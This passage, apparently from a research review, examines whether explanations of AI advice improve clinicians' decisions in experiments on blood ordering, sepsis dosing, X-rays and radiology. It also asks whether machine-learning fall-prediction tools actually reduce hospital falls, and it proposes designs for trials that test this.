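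Most items in a fall model are more familiar to nurses than pancreas volume. But "extra care information", one of the main contributions in five of the nine Charité profiles, may cause the same problem, because a nurse will recognise the words without knowing which entry in the record they refer to or what to do for the patient in response.

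## Whether explanations change decisions for the better

Clinicians can like and understand an explanation and still make the same decisions they would make without it, or worse ones. To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have to record the decisions themselves, which they usually do with simulated cases. In some of these experiments, the explanation shows how much each item in the patient's record contributed to the model's advice, as explanations of fall predictions do. In others, it is a highlighted area on a scan or a written argument, and those results may not carry over to a list of variables.

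### Weight of advice

Many researchers measure how far advice moves somebody with the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

If a surgeon plans to order 4 units of blood, a model advises 2, and the surgeon then orders 3, the weight of advice is (3 − 4)/(2 − 4), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the surgeon stayed at 4, 1 if the surgeon switched to 2, and −0.5 if the surgeon ordered 5. The same formula gives 0.5 for a nurse who puts a patient's risk of falling at 5%, sees a prediction of 15% and settles on 10%.

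The measure is undefined when the first estimate and the advice are the same, because the formula then divides by zero. Researchers leave these cases out, and often those where the two are nearly the same, although a clinician who agreed with good advice from the start has done nothing wrong.

A more serious limitation is that the weight of advice does not depend on whether the advice was good. The surgeon with a weight of 0.5 should have moved further if the patient needed 2 units, but should not have moved at all if the patient needed 4.

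In a hypothetical set of cases, a clinician and a model disagree and one of them is right. Without an explanation, clinicians switch to the model's answer half the time. An explanation that only makes the advice more persuasive raises this to 70%, whether the model is right or wrong. An explanation that helps clinicians judge the advice leads them to switch in 70% of the cases where the model is right and 30% of those where it is wrong.

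| Correct final decisions out of 100 | Model right in 60 | Model right in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 50 |
| Persuasive explanation | 54 | 42 |
| Explanation that helps clinicians judge | 70 | 70 |

An explanation that makes clinicians more likely to follow the model's advice, whether or not it is correct, helps a little when the model is usually right and does harm when it is usually wrong. A useful explanation helps clinicians follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. An experiment that includes only correct advice cannot distinguish between the two, so researchers need to test both correct and wrong advice, each with and without an explanation.

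### Ordering blood before surgery

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 physicians and surgeons who had ordered blood products before operations. They decided on an order, saw a model's advice and decided again. The advice showed the result alone, the result with SHAP values, or the result with SHAP values and a clinical explanation in words. Each clinician saw six short written cases in each format, and the order of the formats varied between clinicians, so practice should not favour any format.

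| Average weight of advice | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Faculty (senior doctors) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Emergency department | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

(The first row is an average of the subgroups, weighted by their size.)

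The faculty gave the result little weight on its own and more than doubled that weight when they saw reasons, but there were only 11 of them. Clinicians in surgical departments hardly responded to the explanations, and the differences in their row could easily be due to chance. The experiment also cannot show whether the clinical text would have worked by itself, because it was always shown together with the SHAP values.

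These results show that explanations can move clinicians toward the model's advice, and that explanations in words moved them further than SHAP values alone, but not that anybody ordered a better amount of blood. The researchers compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, none of which depends on whether the advice was right. If the model had advised too little blood for one of the patients, a weight of 0.73 would have moved the clinicians' orders nearly three quarters of the way to that amount.

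### Drug doses in intensive care

Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The best dose for a particular patient is unknown. The AI Clinician, a system trained on past intensive care records, recommends doses of both.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe for 16 patients each. For each patient, the doctor got either no advice, the doses that colleagues had chosen, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation showing how important the variables from the record were. The doctors did not choose doses before seeing the advice, so the researchers compared their doses with those chosen by doctors who saw the same patient without advice.

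The AI's advice shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour without the explanation and 85 ml an hour with it. For vasopressors, the shift was the same either way. Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. Some commented that the variables did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the advice alone may have moved the doctors as far as they were willing to go, or that simple feature importance was not persuasive.

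In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician and watched 24 clinicians use it while thinking aloud. Each clinician chose treatments for four real patients from a database, one without AI, one with a recommendation in words, one with a SHAP chart added, and one with a chart of alternative treatments added. The researchers picked moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done for similar patients.

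Clinicians rated the AI's usefulness 0.8 points higher out of 7 with the SHAP chart than with the recommendation in words, and its effect on their confidence 1.1 points higher. But they chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time whichever display they saw, compared with 33% when they saw no recommendation. Everybody saw the displays in the same order, so some of the extra confidence may have come from getting used to the tool.

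Half of the clinicians accepted one part of a recommendation and rejected or postponed another, for instance by starting the fluid now and keeping the vasopressor in reserve. Simply counting agreements would not record these partial acceptances. Of the other clinicians, seven ignored the AI, three either followed it completely or overrode it, and two always accepted some part of it. Nurses would probably also accept fall alerts in part, agreeing to a toileting schedule but not to a bed alarm.

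The SHAP chart also failed to explain the recommended treatment, which is what clinicians were asking about. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a treatment for each group, but the chart showed only why a patient belonged to a group. One clinician could not see why low blood urea nitrogen, a routine blood measurement, would lead to fluids rather than vasopressors, and went against the AI. A fall model's contributions likewise explain the predicted risk but not the choice of precaution.

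Neither experiment can show whether patients would have received better doses. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, addressed this by making up the advice. They put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse played by a researcher, and a screen showing recommendations. Each doctor saw six patients, four with safe advice and two with advice to give a dangerous under- or overdose. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out.

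Reassuringly, the doctors caught most of the gross errors, though they would also have blocked more than a quarter of the acceptable advice. However, the weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, and even a small weight on an extreme dose can change a prescription a great deal.

The screen always included four kinds of explanation, so we cannot compare doctors' decisions with and without them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) offers a hint from 19 doctors in the same simulation. The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations per case against 704), but most of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Each explanation drew about 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small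 group.

After adjusting for the space each explanation took up, the doctors looked most at the similar training cases and least at the ranking of variables. But they later rated the training cases the least useful of the four explanations. Asking clinicians is therefore a poor way to find out which explanation they used.

### Cancer referrals by general practitioners

Referral for suspected cancer is a more clear-cut decision, because NICE sets a threshold of 3% risk. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, gave 157 British GPs 20 written cases with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. For each case, the GPs estimated the risk and said how inclined they were to refer. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could change both answers. Half also read how its developers had built and validated the algorithm and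 how accurate it was.

Kostopoulou and colleagues found that GPs' inclination changed 26% of the time, but their decision switched only 3% of the time. The odds of a decision consistent with the 3% threshold rose by a factor of 1.45, and the algorithm had the most effect when a GP had underestimated the risk. Information about the algorithm gave GPs a more positive view of it but had no discernible effect on their decisions.

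That information described the whole model, not one patient's prediction, so the result is only weak evidence about SHAP. The gap between 26% and 3% is more relevant to falls. If a nurse's estimate rises from 5% to 10% after an alert, the weight of advice is substantial, but the patient benefits only if the nurse acts differently as a result.

Over the 20 cases, the GPs' own estimates also moved closer to the algorithm's. The researchers describe this as better calibration, which is reasonable if the algorithm is right, but they did not test what GPs would learn from an algorithm that is wrong.

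### Heatmaps from a biased model

The largest experiment with deliberately wrong advice used chest X-rays. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published it in JAMA in 2023, and the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the design. The 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who took part judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. After two cases without AI, they saw six with a model's prediction, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model that the researchers had made biased. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

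| | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from 73% without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, prediction only | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

Biased predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps recovered 2.2 of those points, but AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that this improvement was not statistically significant. With the accurate model, heatmaps added 1.5 points. If they had helped clinicians recognise bad advice, the gain should have been much larger with the biased model, where there were far more errors to correct.

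The heatmaps contained clues that the models were biased. One model predicted pneumonia for anybody aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density indicates a patient's age, instead of the lungs. Another, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), attributed breathing failure to heart failure in overweight patients and highlighted body fat. Two thirds of the participants did not know that AI models could be biased in this way, so training might help, but the trial did not include any.

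By the figures above, these clinicians would have done better without AI if more than about a fifth of the predictions had come from the biased models, when they saw predictions alone. With heatmaps the threshold is about a third, although that difference depends partly on gains that may be due to chance.

A list of record variables may make such errors easier to see because it names each item. "Age over 80" at the top of a pneumonia prediction is clearer than a coloured collarbone. But age is also a believable reason to predict pneumonia. The experts in Osaka found plausible reasons for associations that ran in the opposite direction in their own hospital's data, so clinicians may not question even a readable list.

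Other image experiments have found small gains from explanations once clinicians already have the prediction. In one described by Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not significant.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

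In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues measured appropriate reliance directly. Nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation. The rounds were at least a day apart. The explanation matched parts of each image to similar parts of the model's training images.

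Their definition depends on whether the model's estimate is closer to the truth than the clinician's, not on whether the model is correct. Suppose a fetus is 200 days old and a sonographer first estimates 220. If the model estimates 205, moving towards it is appropriate reliance and not moving is under-reliance. If the model estimates 230, moving towards it is over-reliance. The definition ignores the distance moved, so going from 220 to 221 counts as over-reliance just as much as going to 230.

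| | Alone | With the model's estimate | With explanation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

Only the drop from 23.5 to 15.7 days is statistically significant. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it.

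The averages hide large differences between participants. With explanations, six participants made smaller errors, by up to 7.1 days, and the other four made larger ones, by up to 4.6 days. One who got worse wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. Those who afterwards called the explanations helpful had mostly improved, which is the opposite of what Nagendran and colleagues found among intensive care doctors. With ten participants, either result could easily change in a larger study.

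Sonographers normally measure the fetus rather than judge its age by eye, so none of the ten was an expert at this task. That probably made them more willing to accept the model's estimate.

### Written explanations in radiology

Language models can explain their answers in sentences. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and a scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

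Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only the diagnosis. The list of five added 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's mistakes. Their figures on how often radiologists followed the model's diagnosis support only part of this conclusion.

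| GPT-4's answer | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, sound explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected far more wrong diagnoses than those who saw the list of five, but did no better than those who saw only the diagnosis. They also followed a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the reasoning behind it was faulty, which suggests they were not checking the steps closely.

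Part of the gain came from more accurate advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The step-by-step group was still ahead after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference. Its advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases in which all three versions were equally right or wrong, although this left out the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups.

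The radiologists could compare the argument with the scan in front of them, but a nurse reading a paragraph generated from a fall system's variable contributions would have no equivalent evidence that the patient will fall.

### Why the experiments disagree

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies that tested explanations with clinicians or other users. More than 80% of the studies used methods such as SHAP that explain a model after training, and the typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally increased trust and confidence in diagnoses, but they often increased mental effort and did not fit the way clinicians reason.

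This agrees with the experiments above on confidence, but is weak evidence that decisions improve. Jabbour and colleagues could not distinguish a 2.2-point gain from chance with 457 participants, so a study of 25 clinicians would miss an effect of that size. The survey also includes only papers from leading conferences and journals, which may be more likely to publish positive findings.

Much of the conflict comes from how often the advice is right. When it is mostly right, an explanation that persuades clinicians will also seem to improve their decisions, as in the invented example of 100 disagreements. Persuasion does harm when the advice is wrong. Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' choices worse. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) cite one in which only 10% of 50 GPs correctly disagreed with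 wrong AI advice about a skin problem. The doctors in the simulated ward did much better, but the wrong advice they received was to give extreme doses, which any intensive care doctor would question without an explanation.

How much an explanation can add also depends on the task. For the neurosurgeons and sonographers, the prediction alone brought most of the improvement. In sepsis, doctors have strong habits of their own and can get better evidence by examining the patient, which 11 of the 24 clinicians whom Sivaraman and colleagues watched wanted to do. The stakes may matter too. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* randomly assigned physicians a scenario about prescribing or one about referral. Those given the prescribing scenario trusted the tool less to be consistent and said they would rely more on their own examination, though the study recorded stated intentions, not decisions.

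The evidence on expertise is mixed. Nagendran and colleagues cite an X-ray study in which explanations improved the accuracy of non-specialists but not of specialists. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, less expert staff found a decision tool more helpful, but adding explanations did not significantly change anyone's trust or understanding. In the blood-ordering experiment, however, senior doctors responded most to explanations, and among the intensive care doctors, experience made almost no difference.

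Some of this conflict disappears when we separate how much advice improves clinicians' accuracy from how far it changes their estimates. Senior doctors may need more reasons before they change an estimate, while juniors have more to gain in accuracy from doing so. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, a study of GPs, cites research in which people who were more confident in their own estimate used advice less. Confidence may matter more than rank, and a nurse who knows a patient well could be more confident than a consultant who has just arrived.

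No explanation format is best in every setting. In the blood-ordering experiment, explanations written as clinical sentences shifted doctors' decisions more than SHAP values did. In radiology, doctors accepted more wrong diagnoses when given a list of five well-argued alternatives than when given an answer alone. A thorough, familiar explanation can therefore make bad advice harder to reject.

### What a test with nurses would need

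None of these experiments asked nurses to act on a fall prediction. *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) included nurses and healthcare assistants, but the advice was a forecast of diagnoses. The closest evidence for falls comes from the three experiments on blood orders and sepsis, which, like fall prediction, used variables from the patient record. Explanations changed how much clinicians changed their decisions in one experiment and had no measurable effect on decisions in the other two. None of the three could show that decisions got better.

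Whether a patient falls does not show whether the alert for that patient was a mistake, so researchers would have to introduce errors deliberately, for example by recording that a patient who walks independently needs help with transfers. The predicted risk would then be too high, the explanation would list the false entry near the top, and the nursing notes would contradict it. Half of the nurses would see the risk with the explanation, and half would see only the risk. If the explanation helps, the nurses who see it should reject more of the false alerts without rejecting more of the sound ones.

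The researchers should record which precautions the nurses choose as well as their estimates of the risk, because the GPs changed their estimates far more often than their decisions. Some nurses should see the alert before forming an opinion, as may well happen on a ward, even though weight of advice can't be calculated without a first estimate. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnoses while late ones had little effect.

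*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes another useful check. The researchers kept the AI's insulin dose but shuffled the variables' contributions, so that each number was attached to the wrong variable. Experts made sure that none of the shuffled lists was plausible, and the doctors did not know that anything was wrong. If nurses in a similar test followed fall alerts just as readily with shuffled contributions, they would be responding to the presence of a list rather than to its content.

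Such an experiment would have to be larger than most in the survey. If nurses accept 50% of false alerts shown without an explanation and 40% of those shown with one, researchers need about 385 decisions on false alerts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten false alerts per nurse, that is about 40 nurses in each group, and more in practice, because decisions by the same nurse tend to be similar.

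## Whether fall prediction tools reduce falls

Even if explanations help nurses judge fall alerts, patients will fall less often only if several other conditions are met. A nurse has to see the explanation in time and believe it. The ward needs an effective measure against the problem the explanation lists and enough staff to carry it out, and the patient must not already be receiving that measure.

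Fewer patients can benefit at each step between a prediction and a prevented fall. Suppose 100 patients are going to fall and the model flags 67 of them, as the Charité model did at its 8% threshold. If nurses act on 80% of the alerts, they reach 54 of these patients. If half of the 54 already have the right precautions, nurses can add precautions for the other 27. If the new precautions prevent a quarter of those falls, about 7 of the 100 patients will not fall. Every figure after the 67 is invented, but the example shows how little an explanation may add. If the explanation raised the share of alerts that nurses act on from 70% to 80%, it would account for about one of the seven prevented falls.

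A prediction tool can reduce falls only if it prompts a preventive measure that is not already in place. *Predictive inpatient falls risk model using Machine Learning* (Ladios-Martin, Cabañero-Martínez and colleagues, 2022) used the records of 22,515 patients from two Spanish hospitals. The variable with the most weight was whether nurses had recorded preventive measures, which had almost twice the weight of age. The researchers could not tell whether this variable raised or lowered the predicted risk. If it raised the predicted risk, many alerts would be for patients whom nurses were already protecting.

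### A yes/no alert in six hospital units

*Clinical Impact of an Analytic Tool for Predicting the Fall Risk* (Cho, Jin and colleagues, 2021) evaluated a prediction tool at a 900-bed public hospital near Seoul. Six medical and surgical units used the tool, while six matched units kept the STRATIFY checklist. The study was a controlled interrupted time series, which compares fall rates before and after a change and uses the other units to detect anything else that happened at the same time. It covered 42,476 admissions and 707 falls over two years.

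Each morning the program calculated every patient's probability of falling in the next 24 hours, but nurses saw only "at risk" or "no risk", with a threshold of 15%. When a nurse opened an at-risk patient's record, an alert led to a care plan that listed precautions in an order based on that patient's risk factors. Nurses did not see how much each factor contributed to the prediction. In the control units, they could open the same care plan from a menu.

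The fall rate dropped from 1.92 to 1.79 per 1,000 patient days in the units with the tool and rose from 1.95 to 2.11 in the control units. The rise in the control units accounts for more than half of the difference between these changes. Patients in the control units were on average four years older, and 24% had a history of falls, compared with 12% in the units with the tool. Cho and colleagues therefore conclude that only the before-and-after comparison supports the tool. That comparison is also weak. Falls dropped by 30% when units began using the tool, but they also dropped by 17% in the control units at the same time, although the smaller drop could be due to chance. Injuries did not differ significantly between the groups.

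During the first year, almost no at-risk patient in either group had a recorded precaution aimed at a specific risk factor. Unless nurses took such precautions without recording them, the tailored care plan cannot have caused the immediate drop in falls. In the last six months, 29.5% of at-risk patients in the units with the tool received such a precaution within 24 hours, compared with 18.1% in the control units. Help with toileting remained rare in both groups, although an urge to use the toilet triggered about half the falls in the Japanese incident reports.

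### Showing nurses the risk factors

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of an approach to clinical decision support for preventing inpatient falls*, tested a tool in six units at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. The screen showed nurses the patient's probability of falling, the risk factors in up to six categories, such as mobility or medication, and matching precautions. According to Shim and colleagues, who describe what appears to be the same screen, the program ticks the categories with the largest SHAP contributions.

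Cho and colleagues (2023) compared the 24 months before nurses got a new prediction tool with the 13 months after, covering 40,839 admissions. They report that falls dropped from 2.05 to 1.88 per 1,000 hospital days, which could be chance, and that injuries dropped significantly, from 0.68 to 0.45. But the paper's counts do not support the reported drop in injuries. The study also had no control units, and nurses got the model, the risk factors, the care plan and the training at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects.

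| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital days | 147,805 | 115,679 |
| Falls | 295 | 203 |
| Falls with injury | 77 | 52 |
| Injuries per 1,000 days, as reported | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Injuries per 1,000 days, from the counts | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Based on the counts, injuries dropped by 14%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 39% reduction to a 23% increase. About 26% of falls caused an injury in each period. The researchers report that patients aged 65 or over benefited most, but the two age groups in their table account for only 147 of the 203 falls and 35 of the 52 injuries in the later period.

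All six units started with above-average fall rates, and unusually high rates tend to drop without any intervention. But research staff visited the wards during the second period, which may have led nurses to report harmless falls they would previously have left out. That could have hidden a real reduction in falls.

The screen may also prompt nurses to do what they are already doing. In Shim and colleagues' list of variables, the "toileting problem" category includes timed toilet visits and a portable toilet seat, both of which nurses start themselves. A tick beside "toileting" could therefore mean the patient is already on a toileting schedule.

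### Tailored prevention without machine learning

A hospital can show staff a patient's risk factors without a prediction model. Fall TIPS (Tailoring Interventions for Patient Safety) is an American tool kit that many units use as a laminated poster. The nurse goes through the items of the Morse scale with the patient and family, marks those that apply, and uses a colour code to match each one to suitable precautions. The poster shows no probability of a fall. It stays by the bed, and the nurse updates it every shift.

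*Evaluation of a Patient-Centered Fall-Prevention Tool Kit to Reduce Falls and Injuries* (Dykes, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports on 37,231 patients in 14 medical units at three academic centres that introduced the tool kit. After adjustment, falls dropped from 2.92 to 2.49 per 1,000 patient days (15%), and falls with injury from 0.73 to 0.48 (34%). The study compared each unit with itself before the tool kit and did not randomise the starting dates, so other changes in the hospitals could explain part of the improvement. The evidence is stronger for falls than for injuries, because an earlier randomised trial of the tool kit found 25% fewer falls but no difference in injuries.

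These reductions are at least as large as those in the two Korean hospitals, so there is no sign yet that a machine-learning model prevents more falls than a poster. The comparison is rough because the American units started with more falls. Fall TIPS also combines a list of risk factors with the involvement of patients and families, and the studies cannot separate their effects. Cho and colleagues (2023) cite two Australian randomised trials in which prevention programmes that were not tailored to each patient's risk factors had no significant effect.

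Calculating a total score seems to matter less than acting on the individual problems. *Divesting from a Scored Hospital Fall Risk Assessment Tool (FRAT)* (Morris, Haines and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in which some hospitals stopped using a scored form and relied on clinical reasoning instead. Those hospitals had 3.11 falls per 1,000 bed days, against 3.84 in the hospitals that kept the score, and the adjusted rate was 22% lower (interval 5% to 36%). An accurate model might do better than the scored form, but it would have to be compared with nurses' reasoning as well.

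*Interventions to reduce falls in hospitals* reviews 43 studies, and education was the only type of intervention that significantly reduced falls in the pooled results (rate ratio 0.70, interval 0.51 to 0.96). This is close to the 0.73 that McLennan and colleagues found. Education programmes vary, however, and *Fall prevention education among older hospital inpatients* (Yi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes their results as inconsistent. A hospital needs predictions to target education only if it has too few staff to educate every patient.

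### Alarms, cameras and sensors

A nurse who believes a fall alert may respond with a bed or chair alarm, which sounds when the patient gets up. Considine, Berry and colleagues (2023) note in *Nurses' experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care* that no randomised trial of alarms alone had shown a significant effect on falls or injuries. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty* cites a pooled risk ratio of 0.93 from two trials, with an interval from 0.38 to 2.24, which is consistent with either a large benefit or a large harm.

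In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of taking alarms away. They randomised 18 wards in Melbourne to reduce or eliminate alarms, starting in different months, and observed 157,037 bed days. Compared with usual use, the rate was 0.22 falls per 1,000 bed days higher with fewer alarms (interval −1.89 to 2.34) and 0.90 higher with none (−2.41 to 4.21). Neither difference was statistically significant.

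This does not prove that alarms are useless, because the trial's preset margin allowed up to 2 extra falls per 1,000 bed days, which would double the rate in some hospitals. Wards assigned to eliminate alarms were also alarm-free in only 29 of 45 monthly checks. Patients on those wards reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less.

Slow responses may explain some of the disappointing results. Pu and colleagues cite observational research in which 52% of alarms were false and nurses who were not already in the room took 65 seconds on average to respond. Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026) describes a newer sensor, designed to warn earlier, that uses reflected light to detect the movements patients make before getting out of bed. Its maker estimates it can give 30 to 60 seconds' warning for some patients. If nurses take 65 seconds on average,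 many will still arrive too late.

Emory Healthcare, an American hospital group, recorded fewer falls and injuries in one pilot unit and then expanded the sensor system to five more hospitals. With only one unit, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the sensor and how much from the new routine for responding to its alerts. The alerts also concern movement that is already happening, so an explanation would add little.

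The evidence for video monitoring is similar. *Fall Prevention Using the Fall TIPS Toolkit and Video‐Based Monitoring* (Al Jabri, Turunen and colleagues, 2026) describes several before-and-after studies in which falls decreased, in one from 3.9 to 2.8 per 1,000 patient days. The only randomised trial found no significant difference, but it compared video monitoring with and without a dedicated member of staff making rounds, so it did not test the cameras themselves.

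Alerts for sudden deterioration may work better than fall alerts because the response is built in. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of a system that automatically calls a hospital's rapid response team. Staff activated the team more often and fewer in-patients died, though this association does not prove that the alerts saved lives. A fall alert usually summons nobody, so the nurse who reads it has to choose a preventive measure and find time to carry it out.

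### How many patients staff would have to review

At the 8% threshold, the Charité model flagged 9,139 test patients, including 1,450 of the 2,164 who fell, so staff would review 6.3 patients (9,139 / 1,450) for each faller they found. The table compares this with other settings that Schulte-Althoff and colleagues report. The last column assumes that a review prevents a quarter of the falls among the fallers found.

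| Threshold and data | Fallers found | Reviews per faller found | Reviews per fall prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, whole stay | 16% | 1.2 | 5 |
| 8%, whole stay | 67% | 6.3 | 25 |
| 8%, whole stay, tested on later patients | 55% | 6.7 | 27 |
| 8%, first 24 hours only | 10% | 11 | 44 |

If a review takes ten minutes, the second row means about four hours of staff time for each fall prevented, or eight if half the patients already have suitable precautions. Many hospitals might accept that, although the precautions also take time. The last row is more realistic for planning care on the day after admission, but its greater problem is that nine in ten patients who fall get no alert.

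These figures count each patient once, but a nurse sees alerts day after day. The Korean tool with the yes/no alert classified 24.5% to 34.6% of patient days as at-risk, depending on the period. On a full 30-bed ward, that would mean 7 to 10 at-risk patients a day and about one fall every two and a half weeks. Even if the tool flagged every faller, nurses would see roughly 140 to 190 at-risk patient days for each fall. The checklist in the control units was worse, flagging around 40% of patient days.

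Alerts can stop being useful when they cover too many patients. UCHealth Memorial Hospital Central in Colorado used to put alarms on most patients, and Becker's Hospital Review's *UC Health hospital rolls out AI-powered fall risk tool* quotes a nurse manager there as saying, "If everybody is a fall risk, nobody is a fall risk." The hospital replaced the frequent alarms with a tool that searches the record for risk indicators. A nurse with ten flagged patients might use each variable's contribution to the prediction to decide whom to visit first. This would be a more modest benefit than preventing falls directly, but researchers could test it.

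### A trial that isolates the explanation

Researchers could test the effect of the explanation separately from the rest of the tool by giving two groups of wards the same model, threshold and alerts, and showing the variables' contributions to only one group. They should randomise whole wards, because a nurse who saw the contributions for one patient would apply what they learned to the next. A third group could continue with usual care while the model ran without showing staff its output, so that researchers would know which patients it would have flagged and could compare similar patients in all three groups.

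In both Korean tools, the precautions on the screen depended on the patient's risk factors, so a nurse could guess the reason for an alert from the advice. To hide the explanation fully, the trial would have to show the same general list of precautions on all wards with alerts. An additional group could see a plain list of the patient's risk factors, as in Fall TIPS. If that list worked as well as the SHAP contributions, hospitals would not need to show the contributions on the ward screen.

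The main difficulty is that a study needs many falls to detect a reduction. Cho and colleagues (2021) calculated that they needed 610 falls to detect a 15% reduction, but their formula used a value that gives only about a 50% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance requires about 1,200 falls. At 2 falls per 1,000 patient days, 55 full wards of 30 beds would take a year to record that many, and the study would need to be larger still because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. An explanation alone would probably have a smaller effect, and detecting a 5% reduction would require about ten times as many falls.

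A more practical main outcome is whether a flagged patient receives a suitable new precaution within 24 hours. About 15 wards per group, with 50 flagged patients per ward, would probably be enough to detect whether contributions raised that share from 18% to 29.5%, the difference between the Korean groups in the last six months. The researchers would still have to count falls and injuries, since extra precautions may not help if they are mostly alarms. They should also record the alerts that nurses dismiss, because an odd-looking reason could persuade a nurse to ignore a correct alert, and an explanation that often did this would be harmful.

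Studies already planned address questions other than whether prediction tools reduce falls. MedPath, a clinical trial listing site, describes a trial at Massachusetts General Hospital in which one unit adds an alert calculated from the patient record, another adds a camera, and a third adds both. Veeva's *Predictive analytics and computer visualization enhances patient safety to prevent falls* lists a fourth unit as the control. Because only one unit uses each approach, any difference could be due to the units themselves. Syfrah (2025) lists a trial, due to start in January 2027, of whether nurses correctly accept or ignore an AI system's fall flags. It measures this on a single day, so it will provide more evidence about reliance than about falls.

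Hospitals that are about to introduce a tool could run the comparison themselves, because hiding the contributions on some wards takes little work. They would need to choose the wards at random before the first one starts, and a fast rollout can prevent a trial. *An opportunistic evaluation of a routine service improvement project to reduce falls* describes a prevention programme that researchers planned to introduce ward by ward as a trial at a hospital in Coventry. The hospital rolled it out faster than they expected, so they could only compare fall rates over time.
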